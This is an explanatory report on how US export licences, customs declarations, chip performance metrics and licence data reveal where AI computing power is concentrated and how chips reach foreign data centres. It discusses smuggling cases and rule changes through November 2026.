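# How governments use export filings, customs records and partner audits to see where AI computing power is concentrated

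## What regulators need to know, and how an AI chip reaches a data centre

AI chips are processors designed to do the huge volume of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A developer needs thousands of them working together to train a leading model, so the number of chips a company or country can use puts a rough limit on what it can build. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell the most powerful chips to China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. Its main manufacturer is in Taiwan, and many of the chips pass through Singapore or end up in Malaysia.

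Governments track AI chips mainly through licence applications, customs declarations, company audits and occasional visits to warehouses or data centres, all of which exist for other reasons. How well this works has become a political question in Washington. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling into China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

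Regulators want to know how many AI chips there are, where they are, who owns them and who uses them. They also want to know whether enough of the chips are linked into a single system to train a leading AI model.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for watching hardware rather than the other ingredients of AI, and credits earlier work by T. Hwang in 2018. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models without depriving others of them, but chips are physical objects. The paper argues that large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, that sellers can keep chips from particular buyers, that computing power is easy to count, and that very few companies can make the chips. It also lists limits, including that better algorithms get more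 out of the same hardware and that some dangerous specialised models need little computing power. The argument that sellers can withhold chips looks weaker now than the others, because a customer can rent a chip over a network without possessing it. Counting also becomes much harder when ten thousand chips have gone through resellers in several countries.

### Place, owner and user

Suppose a company in Singapore owns 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It keeps 2,000 in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and 1,000 in Thailand. A software firm headquartered in Shanghai rents all the Johor chips over the internet, and rents another 1,800 from a Japanese operator in Osaka.

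Compute concentration, the share of AI computing power in one place or held or used by one party, therefore depends on whether chips are counted by site, owner or user. The largest single site is in Malaysia, with 2,000 chips, the largest owner is Singaporean, with 3,000, and the largest user is Chinese, with 3,800, none of them in China. Customs data would help identify the largest site and company accounts the largest owner, while the rental contracts show the largest user. These records don't show whether the Shanghai firm could train one model on all 3,800 chips, which depends on the network between Johor and Osaka, or whether the 2,000 in Johor share a network fast enough to count as a training cluster.

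American export rules now include separate tests for a chip's location, its buyer and its user. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of civilian technology with military uses, published a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the location test, chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The buyer test is older and applies anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The user test is new and requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre anywhere will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company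 with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in one of those places. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency gave circumvention through data centres in third countries as the reason.

A new shipment to the Johor site would meet the first and third tests. A regulator who applied only the second test would not flag it, because the owner is Singaporean.

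### What US rules cover

BIS works with other departments and holds only some of the information. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit office, describes six that share the work on the chip rules: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Some review licence applications, while others stop goods at ports or prosecute violations.

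The regulations that BIS administers sort goods into numbered control categories, of which the two most relevant here are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers and assemblies that contain them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule published in the Federal Register that October, simplified the chip category into two paragraphs, .a and .b, with the most powerful data-centre chips in .a. It also added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other categories. These cover products that are classified mainly elsewhere on the list, for example because of their encryption functions, but are powerful enough to fall under the AI chip controls as well. Anyone who searches filings only for 3A090 and 4A090 can therefore miss servers. They will also find goods that are not processors, because paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.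 Following an executive order, BIS's November 2026 rule replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, so a search for "AI" will miss the newest documents.

US export controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan even if it never enters the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends them to foreign goods that depend on US technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets three conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, which can include testing equipment, is itself such a product. Second, the chip or server must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the related .z paragraphs. Third, it must be going to a covered destination. The November 2024 text covered certain groups of countries, plus companies headquartered in China, wherever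 they operate. The rule now applies worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

Many transactions that come under the regulations do not need a licence. Whether one does depends on the product, the destination, the use and the user. The rule gives rise to a useful certificate, in which a supplier warns the next company in the chain that US controls may apply to the goods. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not accept it as the whole of a buyer's due diligence.

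Three kinds of movement can bring the regulations into play:

- An export, in the ordinary case, is a shipment that leaves the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another, by the definition that CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14* reproduces.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user inside one foreign country, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016).

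The terms "reexport" and "in-country transfer" are a little misleading. A server that goes straight from Taiwan to Johor is a reexport under American law, even though it was never exported from America, and its sender files no US export declaration. An in-country transfer crosses no border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect, and the hardware may not even move. If the Johor operator stops renting its chips to a Malaysian bank and starts renting them to the Shanghai firm, the machines stay in their racks, but under the November 2026 rule the change of use can require a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. BIS does pursue in-country transfers. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case over chip-making equipment that its Chinese subsidiary had passed to a restricted factory inside China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing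 Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

### One chip's route and its records

One of the H100s in Johor begins as an order from Nvidia to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC prints the circuits on a silicon wafer. The processor then goes through packaging, which joins it to its memory, and testing. A server maker mounts it with seven others in one machine and sells that to a distributor. The distributor sells the machine to the Singaporean company, whose staff install it in Johor, and the Shanghai firm can then log in and use it.

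| Handover | Main records | Who holds them | Does a government see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and packager to Nvidia | Orders, production and test records | TSMC, the packager, Nvidia | On request |
| Nvidia to server maker | Invoices, serial numbers; customs declarations if the server factory is abroad | The two companies; customs services | Declarations automatically, the rest on request |
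| Server maker to distributor abroad | Export and import declarations, transport documents, invoices | Customs services, carriers, the two companies | Declarations automatically, but only in the countries that handle the goods |
| Distributor to buyer in the same country | Invoice, delivery note, statement of the intended user | Distributor and buyer | On request |
| Buyer to data centre | Hosting contract, installation log, electricity bills | Buyer and data-centre operator | On request |
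| Data centre to remote user | Service contract, account details, access logs, payments | The cloud company | On request where a government has legal reach; otherwise perhaps never |

Most automatic records are created in the middle of the route, where goods cross borders, and go to the customs services there. For a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, those are the Taiwanese and Malaysian services, so the US government has to ask them for the records. Until November 2026, such a shipment could in practice reach a buyer with no Chinese parent company without any filing to BIS. Under the new rule, which applies at the Malaysian end, the sender needs a licence or, if the buyer is headquartered in the United States, must report the transaction, so BIS should receive a filing either way.

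Chip factories and packagers also act as gatekeepers under a January 2025 rule on how they handle advanced chips (Federal Register, 2025). They presume that such a chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule cut back the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The rule matters less for an Nvidia order, where the designer is known, than for one from an unfamiliar design company that may be ordering on someone else's behalf.

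Server assembly also makes chips harder to count because it changes the unit recorded. Nvidia's invoices list chips, while a customs declaration for the finished goods may list servers or racks. A standard H100 server holds eight chips, and one of Nvidia's newer rack designs holds 72. A shipment of "10 units" could therefore contain 80 chips or 720, and regulators need the model number to tell which.

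The sale from distributor to buyer is the handover that appears most often in smuggling cases. A distributor may sell to a reseller, who sells to another reseller, and each keeps only the papers for its own transaction. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors allege that a network used straw buyers and warehouses inside the United States to make it look as if the chips were for customers there, or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. The case concerns at least $160 million worth of chips for mainland China and Hong Kong. When Morrison Foerster described the case in February 2026, one defendant had pleaded guilty and two others had been charged by criminal complaint. In a separate complaint, prosecutors accuse the people behind ALX Solutions, a Californian company, of naming freight forwarders, which carry goods for other people,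 as the final recipients of chips. If the allegation is right, the paperwork did not show who would use the chips.

BIS's ability to get records "on request" also depends on where the company is. BIS can serve a subpoena on a company in the United States, order it to preserve documents and ask to interview its staff. For a small reseller in Johor with no American office, BIS depends on the Malaysian authorities, on audit rights that the seller wrote into its contract, or on threats. The November 2026 rule lists some of those threats. BIS may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which cuts them off from many US goods, and may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. These measures are strong, but they work better as a deterrent than as a way to get a particular invoice quickly.

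Remote use leaves the least public evidence because no goods cross a border for customs officers to inspect. The cloud company knows which account used which machines and who paid, but the account holder may be a subsidiary or a reseller of computing time. The law has started to require further checks. The new rule requires data centres, overseas factories and chip exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and a Federal Register rule on licences for China requires recipients to screen their remote users as a condition of the licence. Both duties improve company records, but the records stay with the company until someone asks for them.

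### Measuring the chips

A count of chips is not yet a measure of computing power, because chips differ so much. US rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data sheets usually count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. In practice, one multiplies the advertised number of trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

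There is one trap. Nvidia's headline numbers often assume "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the advertised speed. TPP uses the rate without it. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 in its standard server form gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the rate to use is 1,979:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit rate is half as high and gives the same answer, a useful check. For the newer B200, Nvidia's data sheet for an eight-chip system gives 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is 9,000 per chip, or 4,500 without sparsity:

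4,500 × 8 = 36,000

One B200 therefore counts as about 2.3 H100s. Both chips far exceed 4,800, the TPP that was enough by itself to put a data-centre chip in paragraph 3A090.a under the 2023 rule. The 2,000 H100s in Johor total roughly 31.7 million TPP, which about 880 B200s would match. The November 2026 rule sets its remote-access threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it the better chip for many jobs. TPP also leaves out how quickly chips exchange data, which matters for large training runs. But anyone can calculate it from a data sheet and add it up across a shipment. The licence application instructions in force in August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces, told applicants to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in each item and enter the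 total on the form.

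## Using export licence applications and the reports attached to them

A licence application is usually the earliest record a government gets of a planned chip sale. The seller files it before shipping the chips and has to name the intended user, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security may learn of a data centre months before the first server arrives. But the bureau gets no application for sales that US rules allow without a licence.

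### What an application contains

Companies apply online, on a form that BIS also uses for other requests. BIS estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that the form takes 29.7 minutes to fill in. That is short for a sale that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and much of the useful detail comes in the attachments.

The form lists companies by role. The applicant, often the chip designer or server maker, asks for permission to export. The purchaser pays for the goods, an intermediate consignee such as a freight forwarder handles them in transit, the ultimate consignee receives them, and the end user uses them. One company can hold several roles. For example, a cloud company buying servers for its own data centre is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user. A freight forwarder or small trading company listed as the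 end user should prompt questions, as the ALX Solutions allegations suggest.

For each item, the applicant gives the control category, model number, manufacturer, quantity, unit price and total value, along with a technical description and the TPP. These entries check one another. Suppose the Singaporean company from the earlier example orders 125 more H100 servers for Johor, each with eight chips, from a server maker in Taiwan. The form should show:

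TPP per server: 8 × 15,832 = 126,656

TPP for the order: 125 × 126,656 = 15,832,000

A reviewer can calculate the number of chips per server by dividing the listed total processing performance (TPP), 126,656, by that of one H100, 15,832. The result is eight, so 125 servers contain 1,000 chips. If the form listed a TPP of 15,832 and a quantity of 125, either the applicant entered the figure for a single chip or the order is for 125 loose chips. The unit price would show which, because an eight-chip server costs many times as much as one chip.

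The applicant describes the end use in free text, and an entry such as "cloud computing services" gives a reviewer almost no information. BIS could check the claim later if the application included a street address, the site's power supply, the main customers' names and the installation date. Without an address, BIS can place the chips in a country but cannot tell whether three applications concern one large site or three small ones.

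The supporting documents usually include a statement in which the buyer and the ultimate consignee say whether they will use the goods themselves, build them into something else or resell them. For larger sales to China, the applicant also needs an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. Orders, contracts and letters explaining the transaction may provide other details. These documents all come from parties that want the sale to go through, so they are mainly useful as commitments that someone can check later.

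Ownership needs a separate check, because the buyer named on the form may be several layers of ownership below its ultimate parent. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list, then suspended the change that November. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. For AI chips, the headquarters test still applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But if a parent on the Entity List is based outside China, its subsidiary may be able to buy chips without its ownership triggering a licence application, depending on where the subsidiary is.

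BIS normally shares applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend a decision. Officials can approve an application, deny it or return it without action, for example because the applicant left out information. Anyone counting denials should count returned applications separately, since a company may correct one and file it again, and adding both versions would count the same chips twice.

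### What arrives after approval

A licence allows a company to export up to a stated quantity and value, normally over four years, but does not oblige it to ship anything. The company may use half of the licence, or let it lapse because the customer has found another supplier.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as a ban on resale, a duty to screen remote users or a duty to report each shipment. Reporting matters most for goods that never enter the United States. An exporter shipping from California cites the licence number on its export declaration, so the government can compare shipments with the approval. But a server maker shipping from Taiwan to Malaysia files no US export declaration, so unless the licence requires shipment reports, BIS may know that it approved 125 servers for Johor without knowing whether any were shipped.

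Some chips move without an individual licence, under published licence exceptions that give regulators very different amounts of information. The exception for "notified advanced computing", or NAC, dates from the October 2023 changes. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes it as covering certain chips just below the restricted threshold. The exporter notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 25 days before shipping to China or another arms-embargoed country, and BIS can object. In April 2024, BIS (2024) added references to a companion exception for less sensitive destinations, "advanced computing authorized", or ACA. ACA requires no advance notice, so the evidence stays in company files.

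A third exception, for manufacturing, lets companies send controlled chips to qualifying factories abroad for work such as production. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept it in the November 2026 rule. The exception makes sense, since the industry could hardly assemble servers if every movement of parts needed a licence. But it also allows a chip to reach a server factory without a licence application, so the first filing may come only when the finished server leaves.

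*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, October 2024) created a programme for trusted data centres. BIS would examine an operator once, including its owners, customers and security, and suppliers could then ship to the approved site without a licence for each order. In return, the operator accepted reporting duties and visits. This is more useful for measuring concentration than separate licences are, because the information is tied to a site and continues after delivery.

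It is less clear whether the programme still exists. The AI Diffusion Rule reworked it in January 2025 and added limits on how much computing power operators could place in each country. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, writes that the November 2026 rule deleted the entire data-centre framework. In its own summary, BIS mentions only rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and the programme began before that rule. If Gayed is right, BIS has lost one of its few filings that would have described chips already in place.

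Chip factories also report to BIS. The January 2025 rule on their duties, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, also amended the part of the regulations on special reports. Factories file their reports early in a chip's life, and the reports contain little about the data centre where the chip will end up.

### Where BIS required a licence

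BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The relevant ones here are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargo). The table tracks the licence requirement for the most powerful data-centre chips.

| Date | Where a sale needed a licence | What BIS could expect to receive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China | Applications for sales to China |
| October 2023 | Most countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Vietnam and much of the Middle East; also companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate | Applications for those countries and companies; advance notice for some weaker chips |
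| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders | Little under the new system, because companies had until 15 May to comply |
| May 2025, non-enforcement | Worldwide on paper; in practice, roughly the 2023 list | Applications under the older practice, with doubts about Chinese companies' foreign units |
| January 2026 | No new territory; easier approval of H200-class chips for China | Applications for China with extra certifications |
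| 19 November 2026 | D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil; the headquarters test continues | Applications from the five countries, and reports on sales there to US-headquartered buyers |

The Diffusion Rule would have given BIS by far the widest view. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes new global licensing requirements for the top category of chips and the computers containing them, with three new licence exceptions. In May 2025, the month companies were due to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS therefore did not hold worldwide licence data for 2025, even though the rule appears in the regulations.

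The episode also damaged the data on Chinese buyers outside China. The 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries was in section 744.23 of the regulations, but the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips out of that section, as *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies could wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a licence was still necessary, even for a subsidiary outside China.

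Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement. Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap. Either way, the absence of an application from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in 2025 is poor evidence that the subsidiary bought no chips, because the seller may have thought no licence was necessary.

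Licensing coverage can also shrink. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, a group of favoured partners. The UAE is also not one of the five countries in the November rule. On the face of these two rules, the destination alone no longer triggers a licence requirement for a sale to an Emirati data centre with no Chinese parent or significant Chinese users. If so, BIS will receive fewer applications from the UAE just as the country builds more capacity, and it will have less information about that capacity unless some other agreement provides it.

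### The five-country requirement

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement took effect on publication, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on the way, so a few late arrivals may legitimately lack a licence.

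The requirement applies to sales within the five countries as well as shipments into them. Before 19 November 2026, if a distributor in Kuala Lumpur sold 50 servers from its warehouse to a company in Johor, the sale might have left only an invoice and a delivery note. Now the distributor needs a licence and has to identify the Johor company to BIS, unless the buyer qualifies for the American exclusion. Smuggling cases often involve local sales like this one, so requiring licences for them could matter more than the new filings at the border.

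The American exclusion removes the licence requirement for buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the goods must file a report instead. According to Gayed, section 743.10 of the regulations requires these reports monthly, with the first cycle beginning on 1 December 2026. BIS can therefore follow an American cloud company's expansion in Malaysia month by month, but it can no longer refuse individual sales.

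To count chips accurately, BIS would need to keep licence applications separate from reports under the exclusion. Applications describe chips that may arrive, and those chips will not arrive if the licence is refused or the order is cancelled. The reports describe transactions that have gone ahead without a licence. To count the chips at each site, BIS would also need the model, quantity and installation address from each report. A monthly figure for Malaysia as a whole would improve only the national count.

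The exclusion gives foreign buyers a reason to pose as American companies. Prosecutors in Operation Gatekeeper allege that straw buyers were used, which suggests how someone might try this. A buyer could put a US company at the top of its ownership chart while its managers, money and customers were elsewhere. Registering a company in the US is easy, so BIS has to check where the parent is actually headquartered. A newly formed parent with no staff deserves early scrutiny if its subsidiary is ordering thousands of chips.

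BIS mostly gains information about new transactions. The operator of the 2,000 H100s already in Johor does not have to apply to keep them there, although under the separate remote-access control it will have to apply to keep renting them to the Shanghai firm. The destination requirement also covers only the countries BIS has listed. If applications from Malaysia fall sharply in 2027, the cause could be less diversion, fewer data centres, or the same buyers moving to an unlisted country. Sales figures by country would help distinguish these causes.

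### From chips requested to chips installed

The clearest public example of licence data concerns China. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes the tables in these records, dated 11 May 2026, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total approved.

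| Stage | Public figure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million chips | What sellers sought permission to send |
| Approved | 879,868 chips | The most they could send under those licences |
| Shipped | No total | BIS had marked the approved entries "Approved, not shipped" |
| Installed | No total | Needs evidence from the buyers or their data centres |

BIS approved about 26% of the chips requested. The rest were not necessarily rejected, since some applications may have been pending and others may have been returned to the applicant. Two suppliers could also have applied to serve the same customer, which would inflate the requested total beyond what the customer meant to buy.

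The number of chips shipped could be far below 879,868. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite receiving some licences, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. CNA's headline *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) is accurate about the permission, but it does not justify adding 900,000 chips to a count of Chinese computing power. The tables were also six months old when the committee published them, so they do not show what happened over the summer and autumn.

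EconoTimes lists nine of the approvals by buyer:

| Corporate group | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed | 4,000 |

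Company totals change when licences are grouped by owner rather than by the name on the licence. The AMD licence for Tencent is in the name of Oriental Power Holdings, a wholly owned subsidiary, and ByteDance's is in the name of Beijing Zitiao Network Technology. A search for "Tencent" would find 75,000 chips and miss the other half of the company's total. The nine entries add up to 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 of the approved total for buyers or transactions outside this list.

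Seven of the nine entries are for exactly 75,000 chips. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, and Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, are unlikely to need the same number, so the figure looks more like a ceiling for each seller and buyer than an estimate of demand. It is therefore weak evidence of how large a cluster any of these companies plans to build.

The chips' computing power can be estimated by assuming that all the Nvidia chips are H200s and all the AMD chips are MI325Xs, the two models EconoTimes gives as examples. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832. AMD's published 8-bit speed for the MI325X, about 2,615 trillion operations per second without sparsity, gives a TPP of about 20,920. The 272,000 Nvidia chips would then total 4.3 billion TPP and the 300,000 AMD chips 6.3 billion. Together, the 572,000 chips would have the computing power of roughly 670,000 H100s, but this is still only permitted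 capacity.

Licences for the UAE show a different problem with units, which is that figures in the same unit can measure different things. In November 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed that the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country under earlier licences. That September it had also received licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400, in the form of newer GB300 chips. The sum, 81,900 A100 equivalents, is a possible future total and overstates the capacity Microsoft had in the UAE at the time.

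If Microsoft measured A100 equivalents by TPP, the new licences for 60,400 of them would cover only about 5,000 to 7,500 GB300 chips. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the total would be about 302 million TPP. Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 60,000 TPP, which gives about 5,000 chips. At 8-bit speed, the GB300 has a lower score of 40,000, which gives about 7,500. The application itself should state the model and the number of units, which is one reason BIS can count chips more reliably than an outsider with a press statement.

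### How well BIS reviews H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how BIS reviews applications to export chips like the H200 to China, but kept the licence requirement. BIS previously applied what amounted to a presumption of denial. It now considers these applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the applicant meets certain conditions. The MI325X is only just under the TPP limit.

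The seller must show that exports will not reduce the supply of chips for US customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States. The rule also caps the amount sent to China at half of the product's sales to US customers. These conditions produce information that an ordinary application lacks. To apply the cap, BIS needs the seller's domestic sales figures, which export records don't include because those chips never leave the country.

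Some conditions are much easier to check than others. An American laboratory can measure a chip's performance, and BIS can compare the seller's figures with its accounts. It is harder to judge whether a Chinese company will keep prohibited users off its machines for years after delivery. A written screening policy shows that the company knows what BIS wants, but BIS cannot tell from it how the company would respond if a military research institute asked for computing time through an affiliate.

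The House records also raise a question about who received approval. The committee pointed out that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being on the list is a serious warning sign when a licence forbids military use, but it does not by itself ban chip exports. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some recipients were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. The dates of each application, approval and listing would show which sales BIS approved when the buyer was already on the list.

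A stronger test would be to take a sample of approvals and check whether each company has an office and staff at its stated address, controls a data centre with enough electricity, and has enough revenue to support the purchase. Running 4,000 H200s takes several megawatts, including the servers and cooling. A trading firm in a rented office cannot run them there, so its application should identify the company that will. If the file doesn't identify that company, BIS approved the sale without knowing where the chips would operate.

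### Who may see licence data

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps licence applications and BIS's decisions on them secret. The public cannot obtain them through a freedom-of-information request, though the Commerce Secretary can release material after determining that release is in the national interest. The secrecy protects prices, customers and technical details that a competitor could use. It also stops researchers from checking whether BIS applies its rules consistently.

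Congress has much better access. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request the files, and GAO can examine them for its audits. A committee may publish the confidential material it receives only if it decides that keeping it secret would be against the national interest. An August 2025 law also requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on applications involving restricted companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

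Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the 2018 Act when he published the China records, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The release is valuable partly because it is unusual. But it covers only Nvidia and AMD licences for China, in tables from one date, so it cannot be used to judge how BIS treats applications in general.

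Foreign governments have no automatic right to the licence files. Malaysia's customs service may handle the 125 servers bound for Johor without learning which end user the seller named to BIS. BIS can share information with partner governments, and would have good reason to if the importer on the Malaysian declaration did not appear on the licence. Companies can also disclose their own licences, as Microsoft did, but they choose when to do so, which units to use and how much to leave out.

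## Using United States export declarations

An export declaration is more useful than a licence for counting chips because it records what a company says it sent abroad, rather than what it was allowed to send. But it covers only goods that physically leave the United States, and the exporter or its agent fills in every field.

### When companies file and what they report

Companies file export declarations through the Automated Export System (AES), which US Customs and Border Protection runs. The Census Bureau draws trade statistics from the filings, and BIS uses them to enforce export controls. According to BIS's *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)*, an exporter must file if the goods under one tariff code are worth more than $2,500, or if they need a licence, whatever their value. A single H100 costs several times that much, so few shipments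 of AI chips fall below the threshold.

Shipments to Canada can also go unrecorded. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Current FTR*, the regulations that govern the filings, generally require no declaration for a shipment that will stay in Canada and needs no licence. Someone who falsely claims that a shipment meets both conditions can truck chips over the border without filing anything.

The filer must be in the United States and is usually the exporter or a freight forwarder. Air cargo filings are due two hours before the flight leaves. Officials can stop a suspicious shipment in that time, but most close study of the data has to happen after the goods have gone. AES rejects some filings automatically. BIS warns exporters that a licence exception that conflicts with the control category or the destination will generally produce a fatal error, but a smuggler can avoid this by choosing entries that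 agree with one another.

The full list of fields is in eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. These matter most for tracking chips:

| Field | What the filer enters | Use and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Name, tax number and the US address where the goods start their journey | The tax number links filings under different spellings; the address may be a warehouse |
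| Ultimate consignee | Name and address of the recipient abroad, and whether it is a direct consumer, government body, reseller or other | May be a distributor |
| Country of ultimate destination | The last country the exporter knows of | Depends on what the exporter knows and admits |
| Tariff code and description | A ten-digit number and a few words of English | Ordinary servers and AI servers can share a code |
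| Control category | A number such as 3A090, when the rules call for one | The quickest way to find chips that the filer has classified honestly |
| Licence code and number | A licence, a licence exception or "no license required" | The number leads to the licence application |
| Quantity and weight | Number of units, and kilograms including packing | Together they help to separate servers from racks |
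| Value | Selling price in dollars, up to the US port | A rough guide to the model |

An accurate declaration may not identify the data centre that receives the goods. If an exporter sells to a distributor in Kuala Lumpur and does not know who will buy from it, the distributor is the ultimate consignee. The rule on countries is stricter, because an exporter who knows that the goods will go on to another country in the same form has to name that country. The regulation lists eight places through which American goods often pass and where exporters should take special care, including Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the UAE. Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan, which appear repeatedly in the chip cases, are not on the list.

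The declared weight helps show whether a "unit" is a server or a rack. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and a 72-chip rack about 1,360. Ten units that weigh 1.6 tonnes with packing are probably servers, while ten that weigh 15 tonnes are probably racks, with nine times as many chips. The airline records the weight separately because it charges by weight. Matching its record to the declaration is harder than it should be, because the filer must give a booking number for sea freight but may leave out the air waybill number for air freight.

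When the foreign buyer arranges the transport, the buyer's agent in the United States files the declaration, using some details from the American seller. The eCFR appendix on these "routed" exports lets the seller see only part of the finished record, so the seller, which knows the goods best, has less chance to spot a wrong entry.

### Chip models and serial numbers

The declaration has no field for a chip's model. The control category narrows down the model only a little, because 3A090 covers the H100, the B200 and high-bandwidth memory. For servers that fall under one of the .z paragraphs, the filer must put ".z" at the start of the description, which makes them easy to find with a text search. For example, Super Micro servers fitted with A100s belong in 5A002.z, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in the Houston investigation.

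The description may name the model. If the goods have a licence, the exporter must repeat the licence's description exactly, and BIS can use the licence number to find the application, which lists the model in a separate box. Without a licence, the description only needs enough detail for officials to verify the tariff code and the basis for export. BIS therefore has the best information on the model for sales it has already reviewed, and much weaker information for sales the exporter decided did not need review.

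Exporters also do not routinely report serial numbers for chips or servers. The regulations require serial numbers for some firearms and an identification number for used vehicles, but have no such general requirement for a server worth $280,000. BIS may already be able to require serial numbers for licensed chips, because the firearms paragraph also covers "any other export" under a BIS licence whose conditions call for the same information. A chip company might argue that the paragraph is meant only for firearms, in which case BIS would have to amend it.

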